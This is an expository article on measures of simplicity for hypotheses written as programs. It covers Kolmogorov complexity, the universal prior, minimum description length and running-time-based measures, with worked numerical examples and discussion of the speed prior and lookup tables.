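# Measures of simplicity for hypotheses as programs: length, running time, weighted combinations and sophistication

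## Hypotheses as programs, and what a measure of simplicity does

Occam's razor is the maxim that, of several explanations that fit the evidence, the simplest should be preferred, but it gives no way to tell which one is simplest. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information with computer programs, provides a way. If each explanation is written as a program that reproduces or predicts the data, its simplicity becomes a property of the program that one can count. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the central idea in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) traces Solomonoff's work to the problem of induction, Kolmogorov's to the measurement of information and Chaitin's to the nature of randomness.

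The most obvious measure of a program's simplicity is its length. But some very short programs run for an enormously long time before they finish, and it is far from clear whether they are simple hypotheses. Some researchers therefore count running time as well as length. Others measure how much structure the data contain instead of assessing individual programs. These proposals can give very different results for the same case, partly because they measure different things.

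### Writing a hypothesis as a program

A string is a finite sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so picking one item out of N takes about log N bits. Here and below, logarithms are to base 2, so picking one of eight items takes 3 bits and picking one of 1,024 takes 10. Text, measurements and images can all be converted into strings, so a string can represent any data.

In the model of a computing machine that Alan Turing published in 1936, a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time, following a finite list of rules. These rules can be written as a string, so another machine can take them as input. Bédard's universal machine takes the number of a Turing machine and an input, rebuilds that machine's rules on its own tape, and carries out the steps that machine would have taken. One fixed machine can therefore run every program. There are many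 universal machines, just as there are many programming languages, and a program's length depends on which one is chosen. Once a universal machine is chosen, a program's length is the number of bits it contains, and its running time is the number of steps the universal machine takes before it halts.

The most direct way to turn a hypothesis into a program is to write a program that outputs the data. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line loop can print it. The loop is a hypothesis about the string because it specifies the repeating pattern, and anyone who believes in that pattern can predict what comes next.

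Many hypotheses don't specify a single string. Another of Grünwald's strings has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no further pattern. The hypothesis that each bit is 0 with probability 4/5 assigns a probability to every possible string, and a program can compute that probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats this as the general case and describes a complete hypothesis as a probability distribution over the next observation given everything observed so far. For a fair coin, the distribution is half and half whatever the history. For a deck of cards in a known order, it puts probability one on a single card at each step. A program that outputs the data is the special case in which one string has all the probability.

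Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses the same set-up with the formal condition that the probability of having seen x must equal the probability of x followed by 0 plus the probability of x followed by 1. He also requires that a machine can compute the probabilities. This restricts what counts as a hypothesis, since nothing guarantees that the world generates its data by a computable process. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Schervish's quip that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Ordinary general statements are also excluded, but for a different reason. "All ravens are black" leaves everything else about the world open, so it fits many distributions without singling one out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls such a hypothesis partial. It has no program of its own, though many programs agree with it.

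Either form of program can be converted into the other with a known increase in length. If a program gives the actual data probability P, about −log P more bits are enough to identify the data (3 bits if P is 1/8, none if P is 1). Adding those bits and a short decoding routine to the program produces one that outputs the string. Authors use both forms under the name of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that grew out of Solomonoff's 1964 paper. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sums over programs whose output begins with the observed string. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) instead weights programs that compute probabilities, and notes that the various definitions share the key properties. Sterkenburg states an underlying theorem that feeding random bits to a universal machine and averaging over hypotheses with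 suitable weights lead to the same class of priors.

### From a cost in bits to a weight

A measure of simplicity gives each program a complexity score, which is lower for simpler programs. A ranking is enough for some purposes, but a Bayesian (someone who represents belief by probabilities and updates them on data) needs a prior weight for each hypothesis, and the weights must sum to at most one. The usual conversion gives a program the weight 2^(−score), so each extra bit in the score halves the weight.

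If we measure simplicity by length and allow every string as a program, the weights add up to infinity. The two one-bit strings have weight 1/2 each, and the four two-bit strings have weight 1/4 each. The strings of each length contribute a total of one, and there are infinitely many lengths. Bédard recounts that Solomonoff ran into this difficulty. If a machine ignores its input and always outputs x, every string is a program for x on that machine, and x alone has infinite weight on a universal machine that simulates it.

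The remedy is to admit only a prefix-free set of programs, meaning a set in which no program is the beginning of another. Four short codewords show how this works:

| Codeword | Length in bits | Weight, 2^(−length) | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader working from left to right can tell where each one ends without looking ahead. For example, the stream 0111010110 can only be split into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110. The weights add up to exactly one.

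That total is an instance of the Kraft inequality. A prefix-free set of codewords with lengths l₁, l₂, … exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−l) over those lengths is at most one. Bédard's proof uses the last column of the table, treating each codeword as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that begin with 10 after the point fill the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4, and in general a codeword of length l fills a stretch of length 2^(−l). Two stretches overlap only when one codeword is the beginning of the other, so the stretches of a prefix-free set do not overlap and their total length is at most one. For the converse, any codeword lengths that satisfy the inequality can be sorted from shortest to longest and the corresponding stretches laid end to end from zero. The first l binary digits after the point at the left end of a stretch of length 2^(−l) then give its codeword.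 The stretches for the four codewords above fill the whole line from 0 to 1, so no fifth codeword can be added.

A machine can enforce the same condition on programs. Bédard's version has a reading head that only moves forward along the program, and a run succeeds only if the machine halts with the head on the program's last bit. No successful program can then be the beginning of another. This requirement makes programs slightly longer. The crudest way to make a string mark its own end is to precede it with one 1 for each of its bits and then a 0, so that 1011 becomes 111101011. This slightly more than doubles the length. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that encoding only the string's length this way, followed by the string itself, adds about 2 log n + 1 bits to a string of n bits, which is small enough to ignore for long programs.

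A program's weight, 2^(−length), is then the chance that flips of a fair coin, fed to the machine one at a time, spell out that program. The weights of all halting programs sum to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the machine never halts.

Length plus the logarithm of running time also yields a legitimate prior, because adding a nonnegative term to every program's length cannot increase the weights. The logarithm of running time alone does not, because it would give each program a weight of one divided by its running time. There are 2^n programs of the form "print these n bits", and each finishes in a time that grows only modestly with n, so their total weight would grow without limit as n increases.

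Suppose that one hypothesis has a complexity of 10 bits and a rival has 13. The simpler one starts with eight times the weight. If both output exactly the observed data, the ratio stays at 8:1 however much data comes in. If instead the simpler hypothesis gave the data a probability of 1/16 while the more complex one predicted them with certainty, Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by the corresponding probability. This gives 2^(−14) for the simpler hypothesis and 2^(−13) for the more complex one, which is now ahead by 2:1. In bits, the totals are 10 + 4 = 14 and 13 + 0 = 13. The main attraction of measuring both simplicity and fit in bits is that they can be added in this way. The scale of the complexity measure therefore matters as well as the order it gives. Doubling every complexity would leave the ranking of the programs by simplicity unchanged but raise the initial advantage from 8:1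 to 64:1.

Conversely, one can build a prefix-free code from any probability distribution by giving an item of probability P a codeword of −log P bits, rounded up, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out. Bédard gives the example of a race between eight horses, where the chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for the first four horses and 1/64 for each of the other four. The codewords have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6, so reporting the winner takes 2 bits on average, compared with 3 for a code with equal lengths.

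If every prior corresponds to some assignment of code lengths, then every prior favours what is "short" in some code, including priors that most people would find perverse. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the link between codes and distributions as "nothing more than a formal correspondence", since one can use a code without believing that the data come from the matching distribution. Sterkenburg concludes that simplicity, as used in Occam's razor, is relative to a choice of description lengths, just as probability is relative to a choice of distribution. That choice must at least come before the data because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who already knows a string can design a code in which its codeword is the single symbol 1. Fixing a universal machine in advance prevents this, but it does not explain why programs that are short on that machine deserve more belief.

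### Simple programs and complex data

The simplicity of a program is easily confused with the complexity of the string it prints. Each program has its own score, and the string's complexity is the lowest score among all the programs that output it. For example, the loop that prints Grünwald's repeated 0001 has about 43 characters, or some 350 bits at eight bits per character. Another program prints the same string by quoting all 10,000 bits. That program is long, but the string is still simple because the loop is short. When the score is length, the complexity of a string x is called its Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), and equals the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

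The length of any program that outputs a string is an upper bound on the string's complexity, but no single program can show that a string is complex, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found. Even a simple string can have complex hypotheses about it. The literal program uses more than 10,000 bits to quote the data and predicts nothing beyond them, whereas the loop, without its limit of 2,500, goes on to predict further bits.

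Length, running time and sums of the two are scores for programs, so two rival hypotheses about the same data can receive different scores. Each can be turned into a score for strings by taking the lowest value over all programs that output the string. Sophistication and logical depth are defined for the data directly. Roughly, sophistication is the size of the part of a near-shortest description that captures the structure, and logical depth is the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce the string. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, motivate both with a contrast that Kolmogorov complexity does not capture. A string of coin flips has almost no structure and a string that records which programs halt has a great deal, yet one can choose the two so that their shortest programs are about equally long.

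Sophistication and logical depth are properties of a string, so neither can serve directly as a prior over rival explanations of it. Both measures are the same for any two programs that output that string, so they can't be used to choose between the programs. Sophistication indicates whether the data contain much to explain, and depth indicates how much computation it takes to produce the data from a short explanation.

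### Six test strings

Six strings serve to compare the measures, and each is easy to describe.

A string of all zeros is completely regular. A typical string of fair coin flips represents pure noise. The word "typical" is needed because a fair coin is as likely to produce all zeros as any other string of the same length. A string of biased coin flips, such as Grünwald's string with more 0s than 1s, combines a statistical regularity with noise that the regularity doesn't explain.

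The binary digits of pi look like coin flips when one counts their frequencies, although a short formula generates as many of them as one likes. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Its output looks random for a different reason, which is that no efficient test can tell it from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition, in which "efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and much of cryptography depends on this conjecture.

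The halting string has one digit for each program up to some length, in a fixed order: 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Every such string is finite, so some program prints it. But no single program can produce the right string for every length limit, because Turing proved that no procedure decides halting in general.

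## Program length: Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior and minimum description length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes the universal machine U print x and then halt, written U(p) = x. Most of the other measures start from K(x) and add something to it.

Counting only programs as descriptions avoids an old paradox. Bédard discusses the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which has 19 syllables and so describes a number that is supposed to have no such description. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) explain in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin got around the problem by admitting only descriptions that a machine can carry out.

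Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, work out how K grows with the length n for several kinds of string. A program for a string of n zeros needs a short loop plus the number n, which takes about log n bits, so a million zeros take little more than 20 bits beyond the loop. The first n digits of pi also take about log n bits, plus a fixed program that is longer than the loop. Some values of n take fewer bits. If n is 2^20, the program only has to contain the number 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. Every string x of length n has a program that quotes it in full, so K(x) is never more than n bits, plus roughly 2 log n bits to mark where the quotation ends, plus a constant.

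### How much depends on the machine

K depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run every program, it can run an interpreter for V, which is a program r that reads a program written for V and does what V would have done. If we put r in front of V's shortest program for x, the combination makes U print x. Writing K_U and K_V for complexity on the two machines, we get

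K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of r

for every x, and r is the same for all of them. An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than a constant c, the length of the longer interpreter.

The theorem's guarantee is more useful the more data there is. If c is 1,000 bits, two machines agree on the complexity of an incompressible million-bit string to within 0.1%, but for a 100-bit string the theorem rules out practically nothing. Kolmogorov knew about this problem. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote his guess that reasonable machines would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". That is close enough for his own example, the text of *War and Peace*. He doubted that anyone could single out one machine "without explicit arbitrariness".

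It is easy to build an unreasonable universal machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one that behaves like an ordinary machine except that a very short program triggers a long program for one chosen string. In a simple version, the new machine prints the chosen string s when its program is the single bit 0. When the program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest on U. This machine is universal, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit, but s now has a complexity of 1, even if it is a million coin flips. The theorem still holds, but in that case the constant is about a million bits, because any interpreter for the new machine has to contain s.

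Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and let the data grow, the complexity per bit of data becomes the same on both, but if we choose the machines after fixing the data, the difference can be arbitrarily large. A scientist with a finite set of observations seems closer to the second situation. Changing machines can also shift the complexities of two rival hypotheses by up to c bits each in opposite directions, which changes the gap between them by up to 2c bits. If c is 300, only a lead of more than 600 bits is certain to survive the change.

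### Why no program computes K

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings from the shortest upwards, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs are shorter than m bits. The second program consists of the first one, a few more instructions and the number m. Suppose everything except m takes 5,000 bits. If m is 10,000, writing it down takes about 27 more bits, even in a code that marks its own end. So a program of about 5,027 bits prints a string that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction.

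The argument does not depend on the figure of 5,000 bits. If the fixed part of the program takes b bits, the whole program takes about b + 2 log m bits, which is less than m for any b once m is large enough. This is the paradox of the twenty syllables again, but here it proves that K is uncomputable. The phrase about the smallest number without a short description cannot be turned into a program, because no machine can determine which numbers have short descriptions.

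K can still be approximated from above. A machine can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and record the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of the recorded program never increases and eventually reaches K(x). But no general procedure can tell when that has happened, since a shorter program may still be running and may later print x. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on this: "You know, but you do not know you know". In practice, people often compress x with an ordinary program such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file, plus the fixed size of the decompressor, as an upper bound on K.

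Mathematical proof also generally cannot show that no shorter hypothesis would do for long and complex data. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a formal system that proves only true statements can prove incompressibility for only finitely many strings. If f bits are enough to specify the system, a program can list the system's proofs until it finds a proof that some string of n bits is incompressible, and then print that string. The program needs about f bits plus a few times log n, which is far less than n when n is large. The string would then be compressible, which contradicts the proof, so the system cannot contain such a proof for large n.

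### Most strings have no short program

There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1), which is less than 2^(n−k), and each of them prints at most one string. Therefore, fewer than one string in 2^k can have a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. Fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. This bound holds for any machine on which each program prints at most one string.

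All sequences of 100 fair tosses are equally probable, but nobody who saw 100 heads in a row would believe the coin was fair. Ordinary probability theory has trouble expressing the reason, which is that a run of heads has a short program and nearly all other sequences don't. If 1,000 bits really are fair coin flips, the chance that some program shorter than 980 bits prints them is below one in a million. A much shorter program is therefore strong evidence against pure chance, provided that we chose the machine that runs it before seeing the data.

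### The universal prior

Each program has a weight of 2^(−length), the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The universal prior probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all the programs that output it. If the only programs for a string had 3, 5 and 5 bits, its probability would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16.

The universal prior has two versions. The version for finished strings, usually written m(x), is the chance that a machine fed with coin flips prints exactly x and halts. The version for prediction, Solomonoff's prior M(x), treats x as the data seen so far and is the chance that the output of such a machine begins with x. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to slightly less than M(x).

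The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, states that −log m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant that does not depend on x. The shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). The bound in the other direction is more surprising, because it rules out strings that have no short program but so many long ones that their total weight is large. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) calls the connection "miraculous" and explains that if many programs produce a string, a short program produces it too.

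The proof constructs the short program. A machine runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight collected by each string x. Whenever the total for x passes a new power of two, 2^(−k), the machine reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The weights of the codewords reserved for x sum to at most m(x), because each weighs at least twice as much as the one before. The sum over all strings is at most one, so the Kraft inequality leaves room for every codeword. The construction needs a small change because the requests don't arrive in order of length. The last codeword reserved for x is at most about two bits longer than −log m(x). Given that codeword, a fixed decoding program can print x by repeating the process until it reserves the codeword.

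After x is observed, the posterior probability of any program that prints x is the program's weight divided by m(x). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the coding theorem to show that the shortest such program has at least a fixed fraction of the total posterior probability, however complex x is. Picking the shortest explanation is therefore closer to averaging over all of them than one might expect.

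The match is less exact for M. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports Péter Gács's result that the gap between −log M(x) and the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x can exceed any constant. The gap is at most about the number of bits needed to write down the value of −log M(x), which is logarithmic in that value, so it rarely matters.

### What the universal prior guarantees

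Let P be any hypothesis that assigns computable probabilities to the data, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that computes them. Then, up to a constant factor that depends only on the machine,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) × P(x)

for every string x. The reason is that coin flips spell out the program for P with probability 2^(−K(P)), and the machine can use the flips that follow to draw a string according to P. M therefore gives every string at least a fixed share of the probability that P gives it. This property is called dominance.

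A bound on prediction follows in two lines. Score a predictor by its log loss, which is −log q when the predictor gave probability q to the bit that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, an even guess costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs a lot. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to −log M(x) for M and to −log P(x) for P. Taking logarithms in the inequality above gives

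total loss of M − total loss of P ≤ K(P).

If P is 100 bits long, M's total loss exceeds P's by at most 100 bits (again apart from the machine's constant), no matter how many predictions they make. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds on each individual string. It doesn't require assuming that P is true or that the data are random.

If a 100-bit program generates the data without noise, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose we always predict the bit with the higher probability under M. Whenever we make a mistake, the actual bit had probability at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to M's loss. The generating program has zero loss, so the bound limits M's total loss to 100 bits, and we make at most 100 mistakes.

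For noisy data, Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, bounds the expected error. If P is the true distribution, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most K(P) × ln 2 over all time, or about 69 for a hypothesis of 100 bits, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. Hutter also bounds the number of extra errors. If even someone who knew P would get 100,000 out of a million bits wrong, his formula gives at most about 5,300 more errors for a 100-bit hypothesis.

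M limits the regret relative to every computable predictor at once, but it is not the best predictor for any particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that prints only zeros. On a string of zeros, this machine has no loss, while M always has some because it must assign some probability to other continuations. The regret limit can be derived for any positive weights, with −log of the weight in place of the length, so whether the derivation favours short programs in particular is a separate question.

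### When the prior is only approximate

M is uncomputable, and Sterkenburg presents an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can match M on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But this procedure computes the sequence, so some program predicts it perfectly. Anyone who wants to use M therefore has to use an approximation, which must fail on some computable sequence.

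Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the error of a predictor that approximates the universal mixture. They assume that, on data drawn from the mixture, the predictor's expected log loss summed over all time is at most η bits higher than the mixture's own. For a hypothesis P, the predictor's total squared error is then at most a constant times K(P) + η × 2^K(P). The second term is exponential in the length of the hypothesis, and they prove that no better bound is possible for infinitely many hypotheses.

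Their construction shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a 20-bit program generates a sequence, and M gives the sequence's opening stretch a probability of about one in a million. An approximation could copy M everywhere, except that after this opening it guesses 50:50 for the next 10,000 bits. On data drawn from M, the opening comes up about once in a million times, so the approximation does very well on average, with an expected extra loss of at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. But if the data is this sequence, the approximation guesses 50:50 on all 10,000 bits and its squared error comes to about 5,000, against a limit of about 14 for M itself.

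The approximation adds much less error on average. When Li and Teng weight the hypotheses by the same prior that defines the mixture, the approximation adds at most η × ln 2 to the squared error, which is 0.007 in this example. The guarantee therefore holds on average but can fail for an individual hypothesis, and the possible error grows with the hypothesis's complexity. Li and Teng offer this as one explanation of why language models, which are trained to minimise log loss over many kinds of text, can score well overall and still do badly on rare tasks.

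The result also makes the choice of machine matter more. If one trains on the mixture for one machine and tests on the hypotheses that another machine favours, the bound on the average excess error is of the order of c + 4^c × η, where c is the constant from the invariance theorem. With the exact prior, c is only added once, but with an approximation, any flaw η is also multiplied by 4^c. This factor is about a million for c = 10. For the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov had in mind, the bound is useful in practice only if η is almost zero.

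### Two-part descriptions and minimum description length

Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality also shows that, up to a constant,

−log M(x) ≤ K(P) + (−log P(x))

for every hypothesis P. The right-hand side is the length of a two-part description. The first part specifies a model of the data, and the second, the residual, picks out the actual data given the model. A more detailed model usually makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

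The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. Jorma Rissanen proposed it in 1978, with Kolmogorov complexity as an informal starting point. Unlike the universal prior, MDL selects one hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. Practical versions restrict the models to a manageable class and fix a computable code for it in advance, instead of using Kolmogorov complexity.

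Suppose that 1,000 flips of a coin produce 100 heads. If the coin is fair, every sequence has probability 2^(−1,000), so encoding the sequence takes 1,000 bits and nothing else needs to be specified. An alternative scheme, which Grünwald and Vitányi describe in general form, first states the number of heads and then identifies which sequence with that many heads occurred. The number of heads lies between 0 and 1,000, so stating it takes log 1,001, or about 10 bits. There are about 6.4 × 10^139 sequences with 100 heads, so identifying the one that occurred takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the number needed under the fair-coin hypothesis.

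Two further models show what happens when one adds detail. One states a separate count for each half of the sequence (suppose that there are 50 heads in each), and the other quotes the whole sequence as its model. All four descriptions also need some fixed program text, which the table leaves out:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
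| Number of heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Number of heads in each half | 18 | 461 | 479 |
| The sequence itself | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The separate counts fit the data slightly better, but they shorten the residual by only 3 or 4 bits and lengthen the model by 8 or 9, so MDL rules them out. If the first half had contained 90 heads and the second only 10, the same model would have given a total of about 421 bits, the shortest by a wide margin. The model in the last row is an extreme case of overfitting, because it reproduces every flip but gives no prediction for the next one.

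The fair coin can also give the shorter description. With 480 heads, the count and the arrangement together take about 1,003.5 bits, and the small imbalance saves fewer than the 10 bits needed to report the count. The two hypotheses break even at about 460 heads, two and a half standard deviations below the expected 500. The number of bits needed to report the count sets this threshold, so nobody has to choose a significance threshold. With 100 heads, the alternative is shorter by 526 bits, which corresponds to odds of 2^526 to 1 when we turn the totals into weights. It would still be shorter if its program text were 200 bits longer than the fair coin's.

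Using K for the first part gives an ideal version of MDL that does not depend on a hand-picked class of models. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that the minimum of K(P) − log P(x) over all computable models is no larger than the shortest length that any other two-part code achieves, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. (They state the result for models that predict labels from inputs.) They also explain that this settles little in practice, because the constant is negligible only for large and complex data, and the minimum still has to be found. In their experiment with a neural network on an algorithmic task, a solution built by hand generalised well, had a short description and scored better than the alternatives on their measure of description length. Standard training methods that started from random settings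 never found it.

### What length leaves out

A program's length does not determine how long it runs. The halting string, which records whether each program up to some length halts, is an extreme case. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, so their halting string has about two million digits. A machine can reconstruct it from the number of those programs that halt, which takes about 21 bits to write. The machine runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and any still running will run forever. A short routine and 21 bits therefore produce the whole string, which makes this a very simple hypothesis when measured by length. But the machine has to wait for the slowest halting program within the length limit, and no computable function of that limit bounds the wait.

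K also measures only the total number of bits, without distinguishing those that state a regularity from those that record accidents. The description of the 1,000 flips has 10 bits of the first kind and 464 of the second. A typical sequence of 474 fair coin flips has about the same complexity and no regularity. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of astronomical observations, where one part of the shortest program contains the law of gravity and the other the measurement errors. They show that K(x) equals, up to a constant, the length of the shortest description consisting of a machine and an input for it. Many divisions between machine and input reach this minimum, including the one that puts everything into the machine, so the total length does not determine which bits describe the law and which the errors.

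## Running time on its own and as a limit

The short program for the halting string can run longer than any computable function of its length. To avoid such programs, one could measure simplicity by running time instead of length. The simplest program for the data would then be the one that finishes first.

Printing n bits takes at least n steps if the machine writes one bit per step. A program that quotes the string and copies it to the output takes close to this minimum for every string. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, give "return x" as the fastest program for x, and it is about as long as x itself. A program that derives the data from a rule has to write the same n bits and also apply the rule. For a string of zeros, applying the rule takes almost no extra time, so the two programs finish at about the same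 time. For the digits of pi, every known method needs more steps per digit as n grows, so the quoting program is faster, but it contains no rule and so gives no basis for predicting the next digit.

### Tables and other shortcuts

Much the same can happen when a hypothesis answers questions one at a time instead of printing a single string. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay on whether to favour fast models in machine learning, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger writes that if the penalty on time is strong enough, "you just get a lookup table that memorizes everything". A lookup table lists the questions seen so far with their answers, so it can't answer new ones.

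A preference for speed also favours less extreme shortcuts. A program can skip checking whether a loop has finished by writing out the loop's body as many times as the data ever required, but it then fails on the first case that needs more repetitions. Hubinger's other example is a box of bouncing spheres that, in the observed data, collide only with their near neighbours. The shortest program has one rule for collisions between any two spheres, while a faster program checks only neighbouring pairs. With 1,000 spheres and ten neighbours each, the faster program makes 5,000 checks at every moment instead of 499,500. It is right about everything observed so far but goes wrong as soon as the spheres start to mix.

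Hubinger grants that this failure is only partial. The fast program still handles collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood, and data with enough mixing would rule it out. Much therefore depends on how varied the data are, though a short program with a general rule needs less variety.

### When a simple rule is faster than a table

A commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that the argument depends on what counts as time, and that it holds for Turing machines but not always for circuits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines a Boolean circuit as a network of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs per gate. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If all gates work in parallel, the circuit's running time is its depth.

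Suppose a table has about a million entries, so 20 bits pick out one of them. A circuit can use the first bit to discard half of the entries, the second to discard half of the rest, and so on. Each round takes two levels of gates, so the lookup takes about 40 levels. The rule "answer 1 if the number is odd" takes no gates, because the answer is just the last bit of the number. The rule is therefore simpler than the table when measured by depth.

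A Turing machine that stores the table in its transition rules can branch on each of the 20 bits as it reads them and reach the answer in about 20 steps. A program that computes the answer from a general rule can't be faster if it has to read the same 20 bits. But this measure counts each transition as one step, however many transition rules the machine has. The commenter noted that the table loses this advantage if the circuitry that finds the right transition rule is also counted.

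Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function is deeper than a lookup, which he considered a very mild assumption for realistic tasks. He is mostly right, because doubling the table adds only two levels. A rule that needs 100 levels is therefore slower than any table with fewer than about 2^50 (a million billion) entries. A rule of fixed depth eventually becomes faster than a growing table, but for many rules this would take more data than is realistic.

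Counting gates instead of levels reverses the result, because the million-entry table needs about three million gates. Hubinger regards circuit size as the more promising measure, partly because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length, so circuit size can define a prior without a separate term for simplicity. Running time on a Turing machine can't, because a machine can have any number of unused rules without running any longer.

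The commenter's own proposal was to charge for space and wiring as well. In a three-dimensional circuit where signals take time to travel and no two parts can overlap, a table with n entries fills a volume proportional to n, so the farthest entry is at a distance proportional to the cube root of n. If every gate also gives off heat that has to escape through the surface, the number of gates can only grow with the surface area, and the distance grows with the square root of n. The slowest arrangement is a table on a tape, where the head may have to pass over every entry. Leaving out constant factors, a lookup costs:

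| What counts as time | A million entries | A billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit depth | 20 | 30 |
| Travel through a three-dimensional circuit | 100 | 1,000 |
| The same, with heat escaping through the surface | 1,000 | about 31,600 |
| Steps of a head along a tape | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

On a universal machine that reads its program from a tape, a large table is a slow way to answer a single question, but the fastest way to print a whole string is still to include it verbatim in the program. Whether memorizing counts as fast therefore depends on which of these tasks is timed, and both are reasonable ways to measure running time.

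### Why time depends on the machine more than length does

An interpreter adds only a constant to a program's length, but it must carry out every step of the original program, and each may take many steps on the new machine.

Suppose a program checks whether the two halves of a string are the same. A machine with two tapes can copy one half to the second tape and then compare the two in one pass, which takes about 2n steps for n bits. A machine with a single tape and a single head has to go back and forth between the halves, carrying one bit at a time, which takes about n²/2 steps. For a million bits, that is 500 billion steps instead of two million. Carrying several bits per trip only saves a constant factor. In general, a machine with one tape can imitate t steps of a machine with several tapes in about t² steps, since imitating each step means crossing at most about t cells.

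Changing the machine can reverse a ranking by running time. Suppose that on a two-tape machine program A takes 10,000 steps, using both tapes constantly, and program B takes 50,000 steps, using only one tape. On a one-tape machine, A may need about 100 million steps, while B still needs 50,000. No fixed difference in running time guarantees that a ranking will stay the same when the machine changes, whereas a large enough difference in length does.

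Herrmann and Schmidhuber remove the dependence by changing the unit of time. They use the Busy Beaver function BB(k), the longest time that any halting program of at most k bits runs, and measure a running time by the smallest k for which BB(k) reaches it. Adding a fixed instruction of c bits to the program that runs for BB(k) steps can make it run for the square of that time, so BB(k + c) is at least BB(k)². Squaring a running time therefore raises its k by at most c. But they concede that most of the running times on this scale are physically unrealizable, so the scale doesn't help in choosing between a program that takes a second and one that takes a year.

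### Time as a limit

Running time can also act as a limit, which excludes programs that exceed it and leaves the rest to be compared only by length. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Goldberg and colleagues describe it as the best possible compression when decompression has to finish within a given time. K^t is easily confused with Kt, Levin's sum of length and the logarithm of running time.

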